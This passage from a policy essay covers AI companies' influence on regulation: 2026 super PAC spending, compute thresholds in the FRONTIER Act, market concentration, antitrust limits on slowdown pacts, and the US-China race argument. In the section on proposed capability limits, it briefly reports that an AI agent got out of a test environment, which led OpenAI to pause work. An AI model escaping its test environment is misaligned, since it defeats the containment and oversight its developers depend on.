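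Industry expertise can improve rules, as Wei and colleagues accept. A former congressional staffer told them about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. The former officials mixed useful information with points that suited the company, so excluding them would have kept out the useful information too.

It is sometimes hard to tell, even afterwards, whether companies have informed legislators or swayed them in the industry's favor. Companies help pay for technical staff in Congress, and one interviewee thought that more technical expertise made legislators less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could be because the staff spotted unworkable ideas or because they had absorbed the industry's views. A regulator with its own engineers and direct access to models could at least check companies' claims.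 Wei and colleagues recommend that governments build this capacity and introduce reporting requirements that would let officials verify what companies tell them.

### Research funding

Independent academics could also check companies' claims, but research on large models takes more compute than most universities can afford. Researchers may therefore have to borrow compute from a company, which is more likely to lend it for projects it considers useful. Other questions get less attention, even if the researchers report every result honestly. Legislators who later look for evidence will find more on the subjects that companies chose to support.

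Companies can gain influence without changing anyone's mind, by finding academics who already agree with them and offering them advisory posts, endowed chairs or funding that frees them from teaching. One AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a small group of critics of corporate influence at a conference whether they had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind. A large percentage had. They evidently remained critical despite these ties, but such ties make it harder for a regulator to find an expert with no connection to the industry.

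### Election spending

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that may spend without limit, dominated AI spending in the 2026 US congressional elections. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation under a single set of national rules. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures from the tracker Tech Influence Watch cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

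Companies also spend on elections in the states, where most US safety laws begin. Meta set aside $65 million to elect AI-friendly state officials in 2026, according to a New York Times report that *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites.

It isn't always clear who is funding political spending on AI. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive gave $1 million to Public First, while the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Sledge's analysis as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

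The most expensive election contest over AI was the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, for New York's 12th congressional district in Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier developers. Leading the Future spent $8.15 million opposing him, and committees that favoured AI regulation spent $19.26 million supporting him, according to federal election data in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives the same amounts in round numbers. Sledge's lower total of $21.3 million covers only the two main networks, so the other $6 million or so presumably came from smaller committees on Bores's side.

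Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39.1%. Opponents of regulation gained little from the result, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that they would have no say over his policies. The money may not have decided the result, since Lasher was the favourite and was helped by a $10 million contribution from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor.

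The attacks may even have helped Bores, though it is hard to tell how much of his rise in the polls was a backlash. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. But candidates often start with low numbers and gain support as voters get to know them, and more than twice as much AI money was spent supporting Bores as opposing him.

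Even if Leading the Future lost influence over this seat, it could have gained influence elsewhere. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant to signal to other politicians that they will become targets if they push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Newsday (2026) reported that Bores had also warned before the vote that the attacks would deter other lawmakers. This is difficult to test because there is no record of the bills that legislators were too nervous to introduce. At least one politician, Doug Fiefia, was not deterred. Fiefia, a Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won a race for the Utah state Senate while attacking AI money.

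The networks became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost, though the party's poor results overall could explain this without any backlash against AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

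### Companies that support regulation

By late June, groups that favoured stronger safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections and their opponents $22 million, according to Rogelberg. These figures contradict Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Large AI companies do not always act together against regulation, since one of them was a major backer of Public First.

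Companies may support a rule for several reasons. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that companies sincerely wanted to protect the public. Others suspected that a company might want the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors would have to spend more. Companies may also be less supportive in private than in public.

Schneier and Sanders argue in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are fundamentally on the same side, because both profit from the belief that their products are so powerful that controlling them is the world's most important challenge. In their view, OpenAI's allies use "safety" to mean American dominance under slow federal lawmakers, while Anthropic uses it to sell itself as the responsible supplier. Schneier and Sanders see a greater danger in the concentration of wealth and power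 in a few companies, which they say voters hear less about. They propose state regulation, taxes on AI computation, public financing of elections, and AI systems under public control.

A choice between two company-backed platforms can leave out policies that neither company wants, plausibly including a tax on computation. It is hard to test whether support for a rule comes from principle or a desire for publicity. The motive matters less than it may seem, because an audit requirement binds a company either way. Disagreement between companies also gives legislators a second source of technical advice and makes it harder to present opposition to a rule as the view of the whole industry.

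### Dependence on AI investment

The structural power of AI companies depends on how much the economy would suffer if AI investment fell. US companies are spending about $750 billion on data-centre infrastructure in 2026, according to Schneier and Sanders. In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England warned about the borrowing behind such investment.

The Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. That is around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank also said AI investment was supporting global growth, which gives governments a reason to want it to continue.

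In *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, Faisal (2026) reports that these companies' total potential exposure has passed $4 trillion. The figure combines existing debt with leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, so it is not a forecast of losses. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". For example, cloud companies own stakes in AI developers that rent from them. If a developer's sales disappoint, the cloud company can lose both revenue and the value of its stake.

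A safety rule could in principle start such a chain of losses. If a law delayed a new model by a year, the developer would earn less and might fail to pay for computing power it had already ordered. The data-centre owner would then struggle to repay its lenders, and investors might demand higher interest from other technology companies.

Few safety rules would do so much damage. A yearly audit costs very little compared with $305 billion of bonds, but a long pause in development could disrupt the plans behind much of that borrowing. Structural power is therefore likely to protect companies from pauses and strict licensing far more than from disclosure or incident reporting. The Bank's warning does not show that any government has weakened a safety rule for this reason. It could also justify more oversight, because a government that depends on a few heavily indebted companies has reason to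 examine them closely.

Local voters have shown little fear of losing investment in AI data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on November 3, 2026, as Stan reports. A simple theory of structural power would predict the opposite, but data centres create few permanent jobs, and neighbours have to put up with their demands on land and electricity. National governments get more of the benefit through economic growth, so they may be more reluctant to refuse.

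The votes also restrict where companies can build, not how they test or release models. Schneier and Sanders had argued in July that companies could tolerate losing many of these fights, and that opponents mostly stopped speculative projects that might never have gone ahead. In Saline township, Michigan, officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people and got a settlement that let them build it.

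## Would a less concentrated market be easier to regulate for safety?

Having more companies might reduce the influence of a few over safety rules, but a regulator would have more developers to watch, and each developer would have more rivals to keep ahead of. The effect also depends on which market becomes less concentrated. Regulators would face quite different problems with fifty model developers and one maker of chip-printing machines than with one developer and fifty makers.

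### Why few suppliers can help a regulator

Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, but compute comes from physical machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that this makes compute the easiest ingredient of AI to govern. Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity; excludable, because suppliers can withhold chips; and quantifiable, because officials can measure and verify how much a developer has. Its supply chain is also very concentrated.

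Because of these properties, a government could keep a register of AI chips, make cloud companies report large training runs, or require several parties' consent before a risky run. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these ideas are desirable, and some of the ideas need technology that was still at the research stage when they wrote. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which such rules would cover.

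Only the last property depends on concentration. Officials could count chips just as easily if twenty companies made them. But to keep chips from a developer that broke the rules, they would need the cooperation of all twenty, and some would probably be in countries that declined to help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI chip supply chain with that for nuclear materials. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

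Belfield proposes that governments let developers accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they submit to oversight. This would give developers a strong reason to comply even if inspectors rarely caught violators. Regulators could also focus on the five to ten largest companies, because frontier training runs would soon cost more than almost anyone else could afford.

### From a training run to a legal duty

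It would be more direct to regulate dangerous abilities than compute. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, as Belfield points out, whereas they can estimate its compute in advance. A common rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion backslashN (2026) started on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that some of Anthropic's Claude Opus models have about 450 billion active parameters and were trained on about 60 tokens (words or parts of words) per active parameter. That would be 27 trillion tokens and about 7.3 × 10^25 operations.

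The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, so this training alone would not make Opus a "frontier model". But the bill also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results. If these added 40%, the total would be 1.02 × 10^26 operations and Opus would qualify.

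A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts such a run, even if it never releases the model. It is a "large" one if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance. The deadline is 90 days after it first qualifies or a year after the bill becomes law, whichever is later. For developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside body also assesses whether the framework is good enough.

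A training run of 10^26 operations used to be hard to hide. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second at 40% of its peak speed, so 10,000 of them would take about 290 days. With 100,000 chips it would take 29 days and draw more than 100 megawatts. But OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If all of them could work on one run, it would take under two days. An outsider watching the data centres would know that OpenAI could train such a model, but could not tell whether it had.

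### What the threshold would miss

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that make the threshold look too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less. According to backslashN, a later clarification on Twitter confirmed that the figure includes post-training, so these models would still fall below the threshold under the bill's broad way of counting.

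The bill would probably still cover Anthropic. A company needs only one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer, and Nesov guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it. Anthropic also spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026 alone, according to You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Even if only a fifth of that was for development, it would meet the three-year spending minimum of $1 billion for a large developer.

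But the safety framework must cover only "each frontier model of such developer", so the bill would cover Anthropic while leaving out most of the models it released in 2026. Three invented developers show how this works:

| Developer | Training operations | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Required framework and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^26, 8 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 | $30 billion and $20 billion | For the first model only |
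| B | 9 × 10^25 | $6 billion and $11 billion | None |
| C | 5 × 10^26 | None and $4 billion | None |

Developer A might well apply the same safety procedures to all its models, because maintaining separate ones would be inconvenient, but its auditor could not require this. Developer B is large by any ordinary standard, but the rules don't cover it because it trains its models efficiently. Developer C is a frontier developer, but it has no revenue and so doesn't count as a "large" one. It could therefore use a very powerful model internally without publishing a framework.

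Better algorithms will probably widen the gap. Nesov guesses that Anthropic trained an earlier version of Fable with 3 × 10^26 operations, and that improvements available in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a new model of the same ability would need about 10^26 operations, which is the threshold. After another doubling in efficiency, it would need half that, putting it below the threshold.

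The bill requires officials to consider advances in efficiency when they review the threshold at least every two years. Such advances are a reason to lower the threshold, because an equally dangerous model can be trained with less compute, but the bill authorises officials only to raise it. Congress would have to pass another law to lower it, for instance to 10^25, the figure in the European Union's AI Act.

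The bill's sponsors have a reason to want a high threshold. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office that tying coverage to spending would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". Congress could keep that protection and still close much of the gap by leaving the company tests unchanged and extending the framework to every model a covered developer considers capable of catastrophic harm. This would cover Developer A's smaller models but still leave out Developer B.

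Regulators could also measure a company's total compute instead of each model's. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting the compute a company may spend on improving AI capabilities. Under such a limit, a company would gain nothing by training five small models instead of one large one, but it would have a reason to relabel capabilities work as safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore prefer a definition that counts too much as capabilities work over one that counts too little.

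Kaplan's figures also weaken the general case for compute governance. Belfield assumed that progress would keep depending mainly on more compute, and acknowledged that the proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. If dangerous abilities need less compute every year, more companies can develop them without buying enough chips to attract attention. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to develop them, or already are. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. The newest frontier models still take more compute than most companies can assemble.

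### How concentration weakens oversight

A regulator that can find a company easily may still be unable to penalize it severely. Suppose a government's hospitals, tax office and army all use one developer's models. The regulator could fine the developer, but it could hardly order it to take the models offline, and the developer would know this. With four comparable developers, the regulator could suspend one while its customers moved to the others. A threat of suspension is therefore more credible in a competitive market, at least if customers can switch quickly.

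A market with few suppliers also gives outsiders fewer ways to check what a developer says. If several companies train similar models, a regulator can ask one whether another's excuse is plausible, and engineers who speak up about a worrying problem have other places to work. If there is only one developer, nearly everyone who understands the technology depends on that company for a job or for access.

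But competition also gives companies a reason to keep secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of a review in which a nonprofit evaluator works inside a company with unusually good access.

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. A monopolist could not have cited that reason, but it might not have given METR access at all.

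### Do safety rules entrench large companies?

Compliance costs can protect established companies, because a large company can spread them over more sales. If a framework and audit cost $5 million a year, that would be 1.5% of yearly AI spending for a developer that only just meets the FRONTIER Act's spending test for large developers ($1 billion over three years), and 0.15% for one that spends $10 billion over the same period. The burden is ten times heavier for the smaller company, but still unlikely to decide whether it survives. A rule that delayed every release by six months would be far more dangerous to a company with one product and little cash.

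Some of the best evidence on how rules affect concentration comes from Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began to enforce in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%.

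The rise came mainly from vendors that use personal data and from the growing relative shares of Google and Facebook. Slow market trends are unlikely to explain such a sudden change. But the overall effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, and only advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely, was still affected. The economists measured concentration by how many websites used each vendor, so the 17% figure does not measure revenue or profit.

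The comparison with the GDPR is strongest for AI rules that make customers responsible for the models they use. A hospital that might be liable for a faulty model would have a reason to choose a well-known supplier with a large legal department, much as websites kept Google. The comparison is weaker for laws that cover only the biggest developers, because the GDPR applied to small vendors too. The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act exempt most small developers from their main duties. If anything, such exemptions give small companies a slight cost advantage until they grow too large to qualify.

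### Would more rivals race harder?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" on safety. A developer that spends three months testing a model risks losing customers to one that does not. More rivals would increase this risk if they reduced the leader's head start.

As a simple illustration, suppose that *n* developers will each reach some new ability at a random time within the same year. On average, the first will be 12/(*n* + 1) months ahead of the second. That is four months with two developers, two months with five, and one month with eleven. Going from two developers to five therefore shortens the average lead by two months, but going from five to eleven shortens it by only one more. The leader could spend this time on safety without falling behind, though nothing would force it to.

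Real developers copy each other and hire away each other's staff, which makes leads even shorter than they would be if developers finished at random. The leading models are already so close in capability that there may be little head start left to lose. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the existing market as a handful of companies in an outright race to win customers and attract investors, so five developers are evidently enough for a race.

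Competition can also reward safety. Amodei says Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be careful. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. But customers can reward a safer model only if they can tell that it is safer. They quickly notice if a model writes bad code, but may never learn that its developer skipped a test for biological weapons risks. Disclosure rules and audits would help competition reward safety.

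### Antitrust, public compute and utility rules

Antitrust authorities could break up a company or stop it from buying rivals. The safety effects of a breakup depend on how the company is divided. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind had computing power equivalent to 1.58 million H100s in December 2025. If a court split it into equal halves, each would have 0.79 million, still more than SpaceXAI's 0.62 million. The concentration index for the five largest developers would fall from about 2,200 to about 1,900, but there would be six frontier developers instead of five. The two halves would race each other, and each would need its own safety team.

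Separating Google's cloud business from its model business would reduce the influence of a company that is important at several layers of the supply chain, without creating another frontier developer. The independent cloud company would also have less reason to favour one developer or overlook its violations. This looks like the better split for safety, though it would still take years in court, and the separated developer would have to find money and chips elsewhere.

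Governments can instead provide compute themselves. Sastry and colleagues note that some already subsidise access for researchers outside the big technology companies. Public compute would let universities test companies' claims without borrowing the companies' machines. It could also help more people train dangerous models, although the operators of a public data centre can refuse projects or require tests first. A facility with 10,000 H100s would be useful for checking models, but with less than 1% of OpenAI's estimated compute, it could hardly support a competing frontier developer.

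Belfield describes a much larger version, in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs jointly with companies. Belfield argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving such projects to large companies or a single state. It would end commercial racing among the participants, but it would also concentrate the technology further and leave the governments in charge regulating their own project.

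Utility-style rules leave a dominant company in place and control how it treats customers, as with electricity networks. A cloud company might have to serve every developer on the same published terms and keep its own model business separate. This would help smaller developers, but a duty to serve everyone conflicts with excludability, a supplier's ability to cut off a reckless developer. The rules would need a safety exception, and a cloud company could abuse a vague one to refuse service to its competitors. Letting the regulator decide who loses access would be safer.

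### Competition law and agreements to slow down

Developers that want to escape a race could agree to slow down together, but the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals agree to hold back a better product, customers can sue for triple damages. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

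A real case arose in September 2026, when Altman backed Amodei's call for slower progress and promised to match a commitment Anthropic had made on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint draws on the companies' own public statements. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026).

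Public statements in favour of slowing down do not prove an agreement. Companies may legally make similar decisions independently, even if each knows what the others are doing. But a cautious lawyer might now advise a company to say less about its plans to delay a model, which would make it harder for other developers to match the delay.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Judging by the headline, the administration suspected them of protecting their market position. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. A company could sincerely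 want both, since it might want a private agreement until a law arrives. But the exemption would also benefit a company that hoped no law would pass.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose ways to structure safety talks instead. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it wanted to slow. A company in the lead has more to gain from a freeze than one trying to catch up. But OpenAI, which Karpf considered to be losing to Anthropic, also supported slowing down.

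Companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption to work together on safety. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Companies would have to describe the plan to officials first, which is a useful check. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether ordinary antitrust principles can already separate genuine safety cooperation from collusion.

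The answer probably depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a method for detecting deceptive models does little harm to customers, while an agreement on release dates harms them directly, even if it is wise. An antitrust exemption could cover agreements on release dates and still limit abuse if it excluded prices and customers, required a government official to be present, and expired after a year or two.

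Concentration makes such agreements easier to reach and enforce. Five companies can negotiate a limit and watch each other far more easily than fifty can. Concentration also makes it easier to fix prices, which is why antitrust authorities are suspicious of meetings between the leaders of a concentrated industry.

### The limits Altman and Brockman proposed

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that frontier developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argued that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind. The company said it had paused work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent got out of a test environment.

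The proposed measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next token a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8, and better models have lower scores. Measuring perplexity would catch an efficiently trained model that a compute threshold would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason. But developers can measure perplexity only once training is under way, while they can calculate compute beforehand.

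Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Developers measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and keep improving its models through reinforcement learning.

The antitrust risk depends on how developers adopt the limits. Kaplan describes the version from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as one that each company would adopt individually. If Anthropic announced a limit and kept to it whatever its rivals did, there would be no agreement to challenge. Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on limits, which is riskier without an antitrust exemption or a law. A limit that Congress imposed would avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead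 of making a deal with each other.

A limit would not necessarily entrench the leader. If the best developer had to stop at a certain perplexity for six months, the others could catch up, and customers would have more equally good models to choose from. But the limit would also stop a newcomer with a better method from overtaking them, and the newcomer would have to compete with companies that already had more customers and compute.

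Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Each developer would have an incentive to cheat if it thought the others were cheating. An independent checker could reduce that suspicion, but it would need access to training results that companies currently hide from each other and the right to publish a violation without the company's permission.

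## Does competition with rival states justify weaker safety rules?

A safety law that bound every American developer would stop them from gaining on each other by cutting corners, but Chinese developers could continue as before. The race argument against rules that slow a country's own developers is based on this difference. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that President Trump made the argument on September 13, 2026, a day after Amodei called for a slowdown. Trump said the United States was leading China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins".

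The full argument has five premises:

1. A lead in AI brings a decisive or lasting advantage.
2. The rival is close enough to take the lead.
3. Safety rules slow development enough to matter.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the extra accident risk that comes with weaker rules.
5. The rival will not accept similar limits.

The argument needs all five assumptions. If safety rules impose almost no burden, for example, a state can adopt them however dangerous its rival is. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) lists only three assumptions (that leads last, that rules are burdensome, and that being first improves security on balance) and rejects them all.

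### Who makes the argument

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without "European-style regulations".

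Companies made similar arguments in early 2025, when the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. The White House (2025) reported receiving more than 10,000 comments. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and, according to GZERO Media (2025), wrote that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". GZERO Media also reports that many civil society groups used the consultation to warn about AI's dangers instead.

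The companies drew different conclusions from the rivalry. OpenAI argued that state AI laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models and complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also to improve its ability to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

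These companies could sincerely fear China and still benefit from the policies they proposed. But that fear supports some of the policies better than others. If fifty different state laws would slow American developers, that is a reason to have one federal law, but not to make the federal rules voluntary, since a compulsory test takes no longer than a voluntary one.

Companies have also changed their minds. According to Abiri, Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. By September 2026, he was calling for a slower pace.

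### How long would a lead last?

Countries that led in earlier technologies often gained little from their lead. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the example of electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and today every developed country has electricity.

On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, according to figures Abiri cites from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, though part of that fall may only mean that the test had become too easy to separate the best models. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China at the time, and attracted $109 billion of private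 AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

Abiri attributes the rapid catch-up to falling costs, openly released models, and researchers who take their knowledge to new jobs. A result is also easier to achieve once someone else has shown that it is possible.

The best argument for a lasting advantage is based on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes better AI systems. A small lead might then grow very quickly. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to another of Alexander's essays, argues that speed matters most if this happens. But a commenter on the reply pointed out that a developer could be a million times ahead in ability and still only a few months ahead in time.

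Suppose the leader's ability doubles every month and a rival follows the same path three months later. The leader will always be eight times as capable, but the rival will still reach each level three months after the leader does. The lead becomes permanent only if the rival improves more slowly or if the leader uses those months to stop it, for instance by buying up the world's AI chips or sabotaging the rival's data centres.

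The first premise therefore depends on whether some future ability would let whoever gains it first hold back everyone else. Nobody knows whether such an ability is possible. Without one, a country that gives up safety for speed gets a few months' advantage.

### How close is China?

The main estimates of the American lead measure different things. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Alexander, 2025) bases its estimate on computing power. The United States had about ten times as much as China, which Alexander considered equivalent to one or two years of progress.

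| Source | Date | US lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 2025 | 1–2 years | Total computing power |
| Sacks | June 2026 | 6–9 months | Overall judgement |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Closed and open-weight models' abilities in cybersecurity |
| Raschka | December 2026 | About 3 months | Benchmark scores of the best public closed models and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro |

The 2026 estimates of the gap range from three to nine months. None of them covers unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. If Alexander was right about computing power, Chinese developers have done better than expected given their chips, perhaps because they learn from American models and research.

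The best model may also be the wrong measure of who is winning the race. Alexander describes a Chinese strategy of staying a year or two behind on models while putting AI into factories, drones and robots faster than the United States. On this view, the rules most likely to make America lose the race are those that burden the hospitals, schools and small businesses that use AI. *Contra Scott* replies that China's priorities could change quickly. The head of the Chinese company DeepSeek already believes in superintelligence, and the Communist Party has often redirected huge sums towards a new strategic goal.

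The second premise is well supported, but the evidence for it weakens the first. If China can repeatedly get within months of the United States with far less computing power, it could probably do so again after the United States dropped some safety rules to gain speed.

### How much do safety rules slow developers down?

Alexander estimated the cost of rules like those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make large developers publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report dangerous incidents. Two nonprofits that do such tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year by Alexander's estimate. A large company might have to spend $25 million, or 0.1% of Alexander's lower estimate of $25 billion for training a future model, GPT-6.

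People who work at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staff and delays would make the true cost about ten times higher, or 1%. Outside audits and chip-tracking technology might add another 1%. The United States could then train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of 10 times.

Alexander does not say how much time this would cost, but the same figures give a rough answer. If a tenfold compute advantage is worth 12 to 24 months, and if each further doubling of compute buys the same amount of time, then rules that raise costs by a fraction *c* shorten the lead by:

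time lost = lead × log(1 + c) / log(10)

With *c* at 2%, the United States would lose three to six days. Even with costs five times higher, it would lose only two to four weeks.

The $25 billion figure for one training run now looks much too high, since most of the 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations by Kaplan's figures. A run of that size needs about 70 million hours on an H100 chip, which comes to $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A $25 million testing budget would be 18% of that, but the budget covers every model a company makes in a year, and the company's total spending is far larger than the cost of its training runs. At Anthropic's rate of almost $10 billion a quarter for compute and infrastructure, $25 million is less than 0.1% of a year's spending, so Alexander's conclusion about money holds.

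Delays are harder to estimate. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that compliance slows down everyone who has to coordinate with the people doing it. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but the reply contends that the department strains the business by far more than that. It gives no measurement, and Alexander's 1% estimate is meant to include such delays. But that estimate comes from informal conversations, so neither side has good data.

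When a delay occurs also matters more than how long it lasts. If a law required four weeks of testing before release, a company would earn revenue from the model four weeks later, but its engineers could meanwhile use the model to develop the next one. Research would slow down if the law required testing before any internal use. Quartz (2026) reported that Claude accounted for more than 80% of the code contributions at Anthropic by June 2026. Testing before internal use might still be worth the delay, because a dangerous model can also do harm inside the company.

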